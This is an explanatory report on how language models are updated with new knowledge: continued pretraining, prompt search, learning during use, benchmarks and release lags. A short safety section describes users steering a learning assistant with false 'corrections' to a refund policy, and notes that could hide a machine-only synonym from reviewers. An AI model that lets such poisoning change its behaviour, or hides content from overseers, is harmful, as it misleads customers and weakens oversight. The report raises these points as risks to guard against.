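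In practice, hardware also runs well below its theoretical speed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a speed of 6,090 tokens per second for training an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, 6 billion tokens would take about 11 days, though a better-optimised program could be much faster. LoRA wouldn't shorten the training time. In Öncel and colleagues' tests, it nearly matched the results of full training at a rank of 128 or more and saved memory, but it took about as long because every token still has to pass through the frozen weights.

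### Larger models and new concepts

Developers also continue pretraining at larger scales, but usually to teach languages or skills. *OptiMer* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 27B on a billion tokens each of Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adapting a 30-billion-weight Nvidia model to Indian languages on 256 chips. One planned stage covers 285 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as Öncel and colleagues' smaller set. These projects show the method is practical for larger models, but they don't test knowledge of recent events.

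Some evidence suggests that larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions that had continued pretraining on code or maths. They found low to moderate forgetting, which decreased slightly with model size. Some of it affected the form of the models' answers rather than their knowledge. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue with lines of code. Li and colleagues likewise found that their models with 1 billion weights forgot more than those with 3 billion. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to them.

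There is even less evidence about new concepts. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) taught models invented concepts, then trained them on unrelated material to make them forget. It measured how strongly a model favoured the right ending for a statement about the concept. This tests recall of facts about a concept, and a model can recall those facts without being able to reason with the concept.

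In principle, continued pretraining should work well for new concepts. Even sceptics about learning from prompts expect a model to learn linear algebra from further training on many texts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that varied examples helped models use a new fact in unseen questions more than repetition did, and a popular new idea appears in thousands of differently worded pages. But a filter that favours educational pages may remove the forum posts and commercial sites where people first discuss an idea. A developer could check whether an update taught the model new concepts by running the staged test for conceptual gaps before and after it, on concepts that emerged in between. If the updated model can answer the reasoning questions without a definition or examples, it has learned the concept.

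### A recipe and when to stop

Öncel and colleagues recommend a short run on a small, carefully filtered set of recent text, before post-training. They suggest a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, but this comes from a detailed search on Gemma alone. A similar rate lowered OLMo2-1B's overall news score from 0.45 to 0.44, while 10⁻⁶ raised it to 0.50. With the other evidence, a sensible procedure is:

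1. Start from the base model and keep a copy of it. Collect filtered text from after the cutoff, with dates attached if possible. If little of it overlaps with the original training text, add about as much old text and adjust the amount for subjects that change quickly.
2. Write questions about facts in the new text, facts from before the cutoff, and events after the last crawl. The last group shows how much a model improves without having read the answers. Set half of each group aside for the final test.
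3. Try several learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in short runs, and put the best two or three through post-training before choosing one.
4. During the main run, save the model at regular intervals and test every saved version on the questions and on each important skill separately.

Öncel and colleagues found that scores levelled off within the first third of training, or roughly 2 billion tokens of the smaller set. But they lowered the learning rate steadily towards a planned end, so a developer who copies this schedule has to choose the length of training in advance. The Nemotron project held the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end, which lets a developer decide when to stop as results come in.

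A simple stopping rule is to begin the final reduction in learning rate when the score on new facts has risen by less than 0.015 over three tests in a row. Öncel and colleagues' repeat runs differed by up to about that much, so a smaller rise may be noise. The developer should stop sooner if any important skill falls below a limit set before training. They should then return to the last version that passed and try more replay or a lower learning rate. If the score on new facts levels off after rising no more than the score on events after the last crawl, the model probably isn't learning the facts, and more of the same text is unlikely to help.

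## Learning during use, and matching the method to the change

All the methods so far require someone to notice that the model is out of date and collect new text for it. A system could also learn from its own work, for example from users' corrections or from code that fails to run. It can store what it learns as text or in its weights.

As of early October 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a general assistant that updates its weights during use. Current products store text instead, such as summaries of past conversations or, in programming assistants, a file of project notes. Training on use would probably be easiest for a narrow product, such as a tool that completes lines of code, because users accept or reject every suggestion.

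### Notes and prompts that improve

The simplest way to learn from use is to save a note after each task. A more systematic way is to keep rewriting the prompt and testing whether each new version works better. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) use one such method, GEPA, in *Learning, Fast and Slow*.

Suppose an assistant often misreads invoices. GEPA runs it on a batch of invoices and records each full attempt and its score. A second language model reads the failures, writes a critique and proposes a new prompt, perhaps adding a reminder to check whether the total includes tax. GEPA tests the new prompt on a set of invoices. It keeps several prompts, including ones that do best on only some of the invoices, and starts the next round from those.

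The assistant's weights don't change. The method can learn from few attempts because a written critique explains what went wrong, whereas a score only shows that something did.

### Weights that change during reading

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe a model that changes some of its weights as it reads. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has a feedforward block, a set of weights that holds much of what the model learned in pretraining. They replace it with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with chunk length C keeps its weights θ fixed for C tokens and then changes them by

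$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C \text{ tokens}}\eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\,x_t)$$

where x_t is the token at position t, η_t the learning rate and ∇L the gradient of the loss. This is an ordinary training step, except that it happens during use. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the faster block changes ten times for each change in the slower one. The faster block picks up new material sooner but also overwrites it sooner.

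### Consolidation

Behrouz and colleagues therefore copy what a fast block has learned into a slower one before the fast block changes again. They call this sleep, because the model takes in no new text in the meantime. Each round has four steps:

1. The software computes the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block, in the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter.
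3. It compares two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it was, and the student has the updated fast block and the new weights. Training adjusts only the new weights, until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's. The student also earns rewards for continuing passages in the way the teacher did.
4. The software applies the fast block's update and clears any weights that earlier rounds had added to that block.

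The slower block's existing weights stay frozen, so the new material can't overwrite them, but the block needs spare capacity for every round.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material about the new text. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each promising piece, then rewards the model for writing the pieces that improved a copy's test score. Scoring the copies requires a test with known answers, which a deployed assistant often won't have.

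Most of the improvement in factual knowledge came from dreaming. Behrouz and colleagues asked the model questions about a passage without including the passage in the prompt. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, and fine-tuning it on the passage raised this only to 33.4%. The full method reached 48.9%, but without dreaming it reached only 35.7%. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model to write its own practice material, reached 46.7%.

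The clearest evidence for consolidation comes from translation. The researchers taught models two languages absent from their pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model did much worse with both languages' material in its context than when it learned each language separately. A version with three consolidation stages kept nearly all of its ability in both. These experiments used small models, and none involved learning from real users.

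### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the current version of the model attempts a task, receives a score and updates its weights. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. With r_i for the score of attempt i, it computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average score of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

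Training uses unreliable scores in the same way as reliable ones. If users approve two of eight equally good answers at random, training still pushes the model towards whatever those two had in common. These errors tend to average out over many tasks, but with few examples they may outweigh the useful signal.

Tiwari and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with GEPA. In each cycle, GEPA finds four or eight good prompts for the current model. The model then attempts each problem the same number of times with every prompt, and its weights change over six training steps. In the next cycle, GEPA searches for prompts that suit the changed model.

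They tested this mostly on Qwen3-8B, with tasks whose answers software can check. On predicting the output of code and on verifying claims, the combined method matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the training steps. On maths, it needed about 70% as many steps. The prompt search also takes computation, so the real saving is probably smaller.

The difference was larger when the task changed every 200 steps. After training on claim verification, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone improved at code prediction from 18.5% to at most 21.1%, while the model trained with both methods finished at 39.8%. Tiwari and colleagues argue that this is because the prompts hold much of what is specific to a task, so the weights change less and the model stays able to learn. On claim verification, the trained weights alone scored 11.6%, the new prompts alone 10.6%,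 and the two together 21.2%. In maths, nearly all of the improvement came from the weights.

### Eight methods compared

Most studies test one kind of method on tasks that suit it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight methods on the same sequences of stages, using Qwen3-8B in nearly all cases. After each stage, a method can change the prompt, the weights or a stored memory, within a fixed budget.

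| Method | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Rewrites it after reading failures |
| ACE | A playbook of notes | Adds, keeps or drops entries |
| SFT | All weights | Trains on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Trains on answers while staying close to the previous version |
| SDPO | All weights | Favours the better of the model's own answers |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning |
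| Cartridges | A small added memory | Compresses documents into stored activations |
| In-place TTT | Some weights | Adjusts them during reading, then resets them |

The researchers tested every version of the model on all the stages, including those it hadn't reached yet. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on stage j after i updates, with K stages in total. They calculated two averages:

$$\text{backward}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(R(K,k)-R(k,k)\big)\qquad \text{forward}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\big(R(k-1,k)-R(0,k)\big)$$

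The backward average is negative if later updates damaged earlier skills. If a model scores 70% on finance just after training on it and 50% at the end, finance contributes −20 points to the average. The forward average shows whether earlier stages helped the model with a later stage before it trained on that stage.

**New domains.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little.

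GEPA's forgetting may matter less in practice, because a developer who knows which task a user has chosen could keep a separate prompt for each task. Each domain required a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could make finance answers score zero even when their content was correct.

**Outdated facts.** The researchers found facts that had changed by comparing copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In each of three rounds, they trained on 500 changed facts and tested on 50 changed and 50 unchanged ones. They counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the correct one.

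GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA had an unfair advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on the test set of changed facts. Among the methods that change weights, GRPO had the largest single-round gain, 6.2 points, and averaged 1.6 points above the original model. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

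Harrington and colleagues conclude that distillation methods such as SDFT struggle to replace outdated facts and that online reinforcement learning does this best, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Each test fact was worth 2 points, so the average gain from GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, was less than one fact. Many of the supposed changes were only formatting edits. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, though it still didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO, which also uses a form of distillation, both scored about 0.22 in the last round, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

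All of these scores are low. Walters and colleagues got far better results on changed facts with search, so retrieval is the better choice for a fact that someone has written down.

In a test with weak and noisy signals, the model read companies' annual reports, one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GRPO and GEPA got worse. This fits the concern about unreliable scores, because a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one future year remained. On 50 reports, 62% is 31 correct predictions, compared with about 25 from guessing.

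**Accumulating agent experience.** An agent carried out chains of tasks in simulated web applications, where each step depended on the one before. For example, it had to create an email label, rename it and apply it to a message. A playbook from ACE raised a Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the success of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains and to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

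However, the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger model's successful runs, so its improvement doesn't show learning from its own experience. ACE used the agent's own runs, but it wasn't tested on a separate set of chains, so some of its notes may have helped only with chains it had already seen.

### Separating improvement from initial ability

A strong model can score well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) notes that memory tests usually consist of questions about earlier conversations, which a system could answer perfectly without doing any better on its next task.

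Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, solve this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts afresh each time. With r_exp and r_fresh for its average rewards in the two runs and r_max for the highest possible reward, they define

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{exp}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

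In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Suppose it needs 12 queries when it starts afresh and 6 when it remembers the earlier questions. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and if the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent must also discard some of what it has learned.

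The other tasks include predicting sales, forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker. Experts checked that experience should help in each. The table's reward column uses a different baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience, so that readers can compare the systems' overall performance.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
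| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Code, a programming agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |

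Keeping the whole history in context worked at least as well as the dedicated memory systems. The notepad had a high gain but a low reward because it improved a lot from a low starting point, which is why both measures are useful. Some of the memory systems stored a mistaken conclusion and then kept relying on it. In the database task, agents often kept their early beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

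The differences near the top are small. GPT-5.4's gain with full history has a margin of error of 9.1 points, and on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which averages the scores differently, Claude Code ties for the highest gain. Each sequence contains only tens of tasks, so the whole history may fit in context more easily than it would after months of use. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, and newer models may do better.

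Progress within a single task is easier to find. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, agents spent up to 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, and their average score after t hours closely followed

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid the time it takes to reach half of that, and β controls how gradually it rises. With the values for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93), the score rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. The agent had more time to try things and correct mistakes, but this doesn't show that it would start the next task any better prepared.

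### How close a practical system is

Some writers on AI safety think there is a continual learning overhang. Models already have a lot of knowledge in their weights and can learn a lot from a long context, but they can't move what they learn from the context into the weights. If developers found a good way to do this, models might improve suddenly, because the other abilities are already in place. A company's assistant could then build up the unwritten knowledge that an experienced employee has, instead of starting each day without it.

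These writers point to prototypes such as Behrouz and colleagues' model. They also expect Google to try such designs at a larger scale, since Jeff Dean, a senior scientist there, has said that future Gemini models could use an earlier one, Titans. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* offers some support. It argues that larger pretrained models suffer much less from interference between old and new material, because otherwise developers couldn't put them through several very different stages of training in a row.

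But the essay also argues that forgetting is no longer the main obstacle. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts finds the next one easier, and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Language models don't yet reliably build on earlier learning in this way. The author thinks notes, retrieval and distillation might be enough if developers combined them well, but that systems may instead need to learn over every timescale, without a sharp boundary between context and weights.

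Learning during use also faces practical objections. The largest model in the original Titans experiments had only 760 million weights. Pretraining also gives models little practice at learning from feedback. Finally, a provider can serve many users cheaply because all the users share the same weights. A separate copy of an 8-billion-weight model for each user would take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 16 petabytes for a million users. Small adapters would need far less storage but would still make it harder to process users' requests together.

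Part of the disagreement is over whether weight updates are necessary. If a model can learn new concepts from notes and a long context, better note-taking may be enough for most jobs. If the sceptics about learning from prompts are right, notes will help a model remember a company's procedures but not master an unfamiliar subject. For now, systems that store notes as text are practical and moderately useful. Frequent weight updates seem feasible for narrow products with reliable feedback, but there is little evidence yet that a general assistant could learn this way for months without someone checking each update.

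### What a developer loses when weights keep changing

A safety test applies to the weights that the developer tested. If the weights change overnight, the model that customers use in the morning is one that nobody has tested. Even small risks add up. If each daily update had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year would be

$$1-0.999^{365}\approx 31\%$$

Learning during use also makes faults harder to investigate. An engineer can rerun a harmful conversation on the same model if its weights are fixed, but if they keep changing, the company needs a copy saved at that moment, and a separate one for each user if each has a different version. A bad lesson is also hard to remove once later updates have built on it.

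Harrington and colleagues warn that a model that absorbs new information quickly is easier to steer with false data. For example, a group of customers could deliberately and repeatedly "correct" an assistant about a refund policy until it promised refunds the company doesn't offer.

Stored notes carry some of the same risks, since they change behaviour without changing the weights. But a developer can usually read a note, delete it and see whether the behaviour goes away. This isn't foolproof, because a note could contain a machine-only synonym.

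A compromise is to collect experience continuously but update the weights only at set times. The developer trains a copy, runs the full set of tests on it and releases it only if it passes, keeping the previous version in case of problems. Updates take longer to reach users, but each released version has fixed weights.

### Choosing a method

A developer can choose among all these methods by working through the following steps:

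1. Find out what is missing with the staged test for conceptual gaps.
2. If the fact or definition is enough, keep it outside the weights. Put it in the prompt if it is short and most questions need it, and use retrieval otherwise.
3. If the model needs examples or a longer explanation, supply those in context first. Consider training only if this costs too much or the model keeps returning to its old answers.
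4. If training is worthwhile, fine-tune on a small, stable set of documents, or continue pretraining on a large and varied body of new text. Add old material and test the old skills.
5. If even a full explanation doesn't help, rule out context distillation. Continue pretraining if enough text exists. If it doesn't, have people handle these questions.
6. Let the system learn from use where something other than the model can check the results. Start with notes, and train on the results only in tested releases.

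Suppose a company sells software for analysing laboratory data and runs an assistant for its customers. In one month, it changes its price list, releases a new version of its programming library, and gains customers from a field of study that emerged after the assistant's knowledge cutoff.

**The price list.** The model already has the concept of a price and lacks only the new numbers, so the assistant should look up the price in the company's database every time it is asked about one. Training the model on the new prices would be slow and unreliable, and the next price change would make it out of date again. The company should remove old price lists from the search index and test the assistant with questions that mention an old price, such as "Is the basic licence still $400?" The assistant shouldn't learn prices from customers' corrections.

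**The programming library.** The model has learned the old version well and may keep writing commands that no longer work. The company should first retrieve the relevant pages of the new guide and let the assistant run its code. Error messages provide feedback that doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its code, so the assistant can save a note about each fix that works, with the version number.

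Whether to train depends on cost and on how long the new version will last. If training and testing cost F, the assistant answers n questions a day, and training saves c per question, the update pays for itself after

$$\frac{F}{n\,c}\ \text{days}$$

Suppose the guide is 30,000 tokens long and processing input costs $3 per million tokens. Including the guide every time costs 9 cents per question, or $450 a day for 5,000 questions. A $20,000 update that makes the guide unnecessary would pay for itself in about 44 days. But if retrieval can select the right 3,000 tokens, the update saves only $45 a day and takes about 444 days to pay for itself, by which time there will probably be another version.

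Training may still be worthwhile if the model keeps using old commands even when given the right page. The company could fine-tune it on working examples and then use reinforcement learning, scoring its code with automated tests. Some customers will stay on the old version, so the training material should include both versions, clearly labelled.

**The new field.** Customers' questions may depend on several new ideas at once, so the company should run the staged test with questions written by someone who works in the field. If the assistant reasons correctly with a good introduction in its context window, retrieval should fetch that introduction along with any specialised paper. If the assistant can repeat the definitions but fails when it has to combine them, more search results are unlikely to help.

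Continued pretraining is then the best option, if the field has produced enough varied text. Fine-tuning on three or four papers would probably teach the assistant to repeat their claims but not to reason from them. Learning from use is risky here too, because few customers can tell whether an answer is right, so their approval would reward answers that merely sound convincing. Until enough text exists, the assistant can find papers and explain the parts it handles reliably, and the company's scientists should answer questions about the rest.

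## How quickly the update cycle can run

A new idea enters a model's weights only after people have written about it and a developer has trained the model on that writing. The training can be quick, since updating a small model on a few billion tokens takes days. But in 2026 the leading developers typically released a model about four months after its training data cutoff.

### Where more computing power helps

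| Stage | Does more computing power shorten it? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| People write about the change | No | How soon people understand it and publish |
| The developer collects and filters text | Partly | Websites' limits on crawlers, licences, scanning of paper |
| Pretraining | Yes, up to a point | Each training step needs the result of the one before |
| Post-training | Partly | Human judgements, practice tasks that take hours |
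| Testing | Partly | Experts' time, repairs after a failed test |
| Release | No | Limited previews, requests from governments |
| Users move to the new model | No | Customers' own testing |

How fast a developer can collect pages depends on the websites it crawls. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which European Union law requires for Claude Opus 5, describes a crawler that generally follows a site's instructions on how long to wait between requests. If a site specifies ten seconds, a crawler that complies can collect at most 8,640 pages a day from it, however many machines the developer owns. Filtering is easier to speed up because separate computers can score different pages at the same time.

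Pretraining benefits most from extra chips. If a run needs C operations and the developer has n chips, each with a top speed of s operations per second and in effective use for a fraction u of the time, the run takes

$$T=\frac{C}{n\,s\,u}$$

A hypothetical training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 87 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of it. Doubling the number of chips would cut this to 43 days at best, but a developer may prefer to use the extra chips to train a larger model in the same 87 days.

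The rest of the cycle limits how much time faster training can save. Suppose eight months pass between the data cutoff and release, of which three are computation and five are work that more computing power can't speed up. Doubling the computing power would shorten the total to 6.5 months, and a tenfold increase would shorten it to 5.3.

More computing power also lets a developer run several cycles at once. The training text for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, ended at 30 April, about two months before OpenAI first offered a preview of the previous flagship. When cycles overlap, a developer can release models more often even if each takes just as long to make.

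### Stated cutoffs and release dates

Anthropic gives two dates for its models, the end of the training data and the end of reliable knowledge. OpenAI gives one, in documentation pages such as *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Google DeepMind gives a date of March 2026 in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

The table counts the lag from the latest date the developer states. Brackets show any earlier date and the lag from it. The cutoffs for Grok, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 come from Temso's *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list that a marketing software company compiled from developers' documentation. Where dates give only the month, the lag can be off by almost a month.

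| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Mar 2025 (Jan 2025) | May 2025 | 2 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 (Jan 2025) | Sep 2025 | 2 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 (May 2025) | Nov 2025 | 3 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Aug 2025 (May 2025) | Feb 2026 | 6 (9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | 2 |
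| Claude Opus 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Jun 2026 | Nov 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | Mar 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Dec 2025 | Apr 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apr 2026 | Sep 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | Dec 2025 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | May 2026 | 16 |
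| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Mar 2026 | Jul 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mar 2026 (Jan 2025) | Sep 2026 | 6 (20) |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Jul 2025 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | Sep 2026 | 4 |

The lag has shrunk at three of the four developers. OpenAI's fell from about 11 months to 4 with GPT-5.2 and has stayed at 4 or 5 for each model with a newer cutoff. Google's and xAI's have also fallen to about 4 months, although Google's figure doesn't account for the domains in which knowledge may stop in early 2025.

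Anthropic's lag shows no such trend when counted from the end of the training data. It was two months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 with data up to April, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. But the gap between Anthropic's two dates has shrunk, from six months for Sonnet 4.5 to nothing for the models of mid-2026. Anthropic may have got better at finding recent text or may have changed how it decides what counts as reliable. It would still be surprising if these models knew as much about May 2026 as about May 2025, since people had a year longer to write about the earlier month.

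Stated dates are also imprecise. A later version of the same Anthropic help page put the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data at August 2025, while the company's table of models gives January 2026. Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic used some data collected as late as July, the month of its release. The published summary doesn't divide the data by training stage, so the later data may have been practice material for post-training rather than news. Measured cutoffs avoid some of these ambiguities, but Pęzik and colleagues' published measurements don't cover the models of 2026.

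### New pretraining or an older base

A newer version number doesn't imply a newly pretrained model. Google is unusually open about which earlier models its releases derive from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) traces Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) traces Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore came out in May 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes another descendant of Gemini 3 Pro, released in March 2026.

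For other developers, outsiders have to rely on clues such as the tokenizer, which is hard to change without a lot of retraining because the embeddings belong to particular tokens. A million tokens hold about 750,000 words for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 555,000 for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic confirms that Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer. The new tokenizer and a cutoff five months later suggest that Opus 4.7 has a new base model. Opus 4.8 has the same cutoff and the same number of words per token as Opus 4.7, so it could well be the same base model with further post-training.

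Two models can share a cutoff for other reasons, though, such as when a developer pretrains a large and a small model separately on the same text. All four models in Anthropic's autumn 2026 line-up, from the cheapest to the most expensive, have a June cutoff. Cutoffs measured by asking a model questions are somewhat stronger evidence, since they reflect what the model learned. Pęzik and colleagues found a likely cutoff of October 2023 for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which Meta released about five months apart.

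A later cutoff doesn't prove that the base is new either, because a developer can continue pretraining an old one. Google may have added newer text on some subjects to a base from early 2025, which would explain the uneven knowledge of the recent Gemini Flash models, but it hasn't said that it did. When OpenAI announced Astra, it credited large investments in pretraining, among other things, but didn't say whether it had started from scratch.

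Users can observe whether a release brings a later cutoff. Seven of the 13 releases from 2026 in the table did, with a median lag of 4 months. The other six reused the cutoff of an earlier model from the same developer, and their median lag was 6 months.

### How old the knowledge in service is

Let L be the lag from cutoff to release and R the interval before a model with a later cutoff replaces it. On the day of release, the model's knowledge is L old. It ages by a day every day until the replacement arrives, when it is L + R old. If users always have the newest model, the average age over the interval is

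$$\frac{1}{R}\int_0^R (L+u)\,du = L+\frac{R}{2}$$

OpenAI's releases in mid-2026 are a real example. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists a release date of 23 April and a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's knowledge was therefore 143 days old at release, and 220 days old when GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge was also 143 days old at release, and 199 days old when OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. Over the whole period from 23 April to 3 September, the newest model's knowledge was on average 177 days old, or nearly six months.

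These ages apply to facts that people write about at once. For a new idea, a model also needs enough varied text to learn from, which takes a further time W to accumulate. Then

$$\text{average delay}=W+L+\frac{R}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{longest delay}=W+L+R$$

People take W months to write enough about a new idea for a model to learn it. The next training cutoff comes up to R months after that, or R/2 months on average. The model trained on that data then takes L months to reach users.

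As an illustration, let W be 12 months, L 8 and R 4. The average delay is 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 months, the shortest is 20 and the longest is 24. Starting from these values, halving one of the three at a time gives:

| Change | Average delay in months |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| W halved to 6 | 16 |
| L halved to 4 | 18 |
| R halved to 2 | 21 |

An L of 8 months is pessimistic by 2026 standards. If L is 4 months and R is 3 months, the average delay is 17.5 months, and W makes up more than two thirds of it. Nobody has measured W well, and it must vary widely between ideas. A new programming tool may have thousands of tutorials within weeks, while a concept in a small academic field may have a dozen papers after two years.

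L should start at the end of the training data here. Anthropic's reliable date already includes some time for people to write about recent events, so starting L from that date and also using W would count part of the delay twice.

### Frequent releases

R in these formulas is the time between releases that give users a later cutoff, which can be much longer than the time between releases overall. OpenAI went through seven version numbers from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6.1 in late September 2026, about one every month and a half. But GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 all had a cutoff of August 2025, and OpenAI's leading models moved to a later cutoff only in April, July and September, about every three months.

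Google released Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in July, August and September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* list a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, the same as the 3.8 card. Someone who upgraded every month was therefore using a model whose knowledge was about four months old in July, five in August and six in September, just as if they had kept the July model.

Developers have good reasons to release models without newer knowledge. Post-training can make a model better at programming, or a smaller model can do nearly the same work for less money. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra performance". It has the same 30 April cutoff as Astra and costs a fifth as much for input and output. A model can therefore take the lead without a later knowledge cutoff, so how often the best model changes is a measure of competition in ability.

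The most expensive model may not be the most current. According to Temso, the OpenAI model with the latest cutoff as of November 2026 was GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and efficient model released on 26 October with a cutoff of 1 June. Smaller models take less time to train, which may be why OpenAI can update them later in the cycle.

### Testing, previews and pauses

Developers can automate much of safety testing. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for misleading behaviour. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, an automated attacker tried 54 scenarios 200 times each on Claude Haiku 5.5. With enough chips, a developer can run thousands of such sessions at once.

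Tests with people are slower than automated tests, and the most capable models need more of them. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons with automated tests alone, without human experts or participants, because the model wasn't at the frontier. The models with the newest abilities are therefore likely to spend longest in testing. Failed tests also add time, because the developer has to repair the model or its safeguards and then test again.

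OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It then gave a small group of partners a preview on 26 June, at the request of the United States government. General release followed on 9 July, as announced in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* on OpenAI's developer forum. The preview took up 13 of the 143 days between cutoff and general release, or 9%. The earlier safeguard work probably took longer, but some of it may have overlapped with post-training.

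Google's Gemini 4 Argon also took 13 days to go from a small group of cybersecurity specialists to paying developers, according to Temso's dates. Google hasn't published a knowledge cutoff for it.

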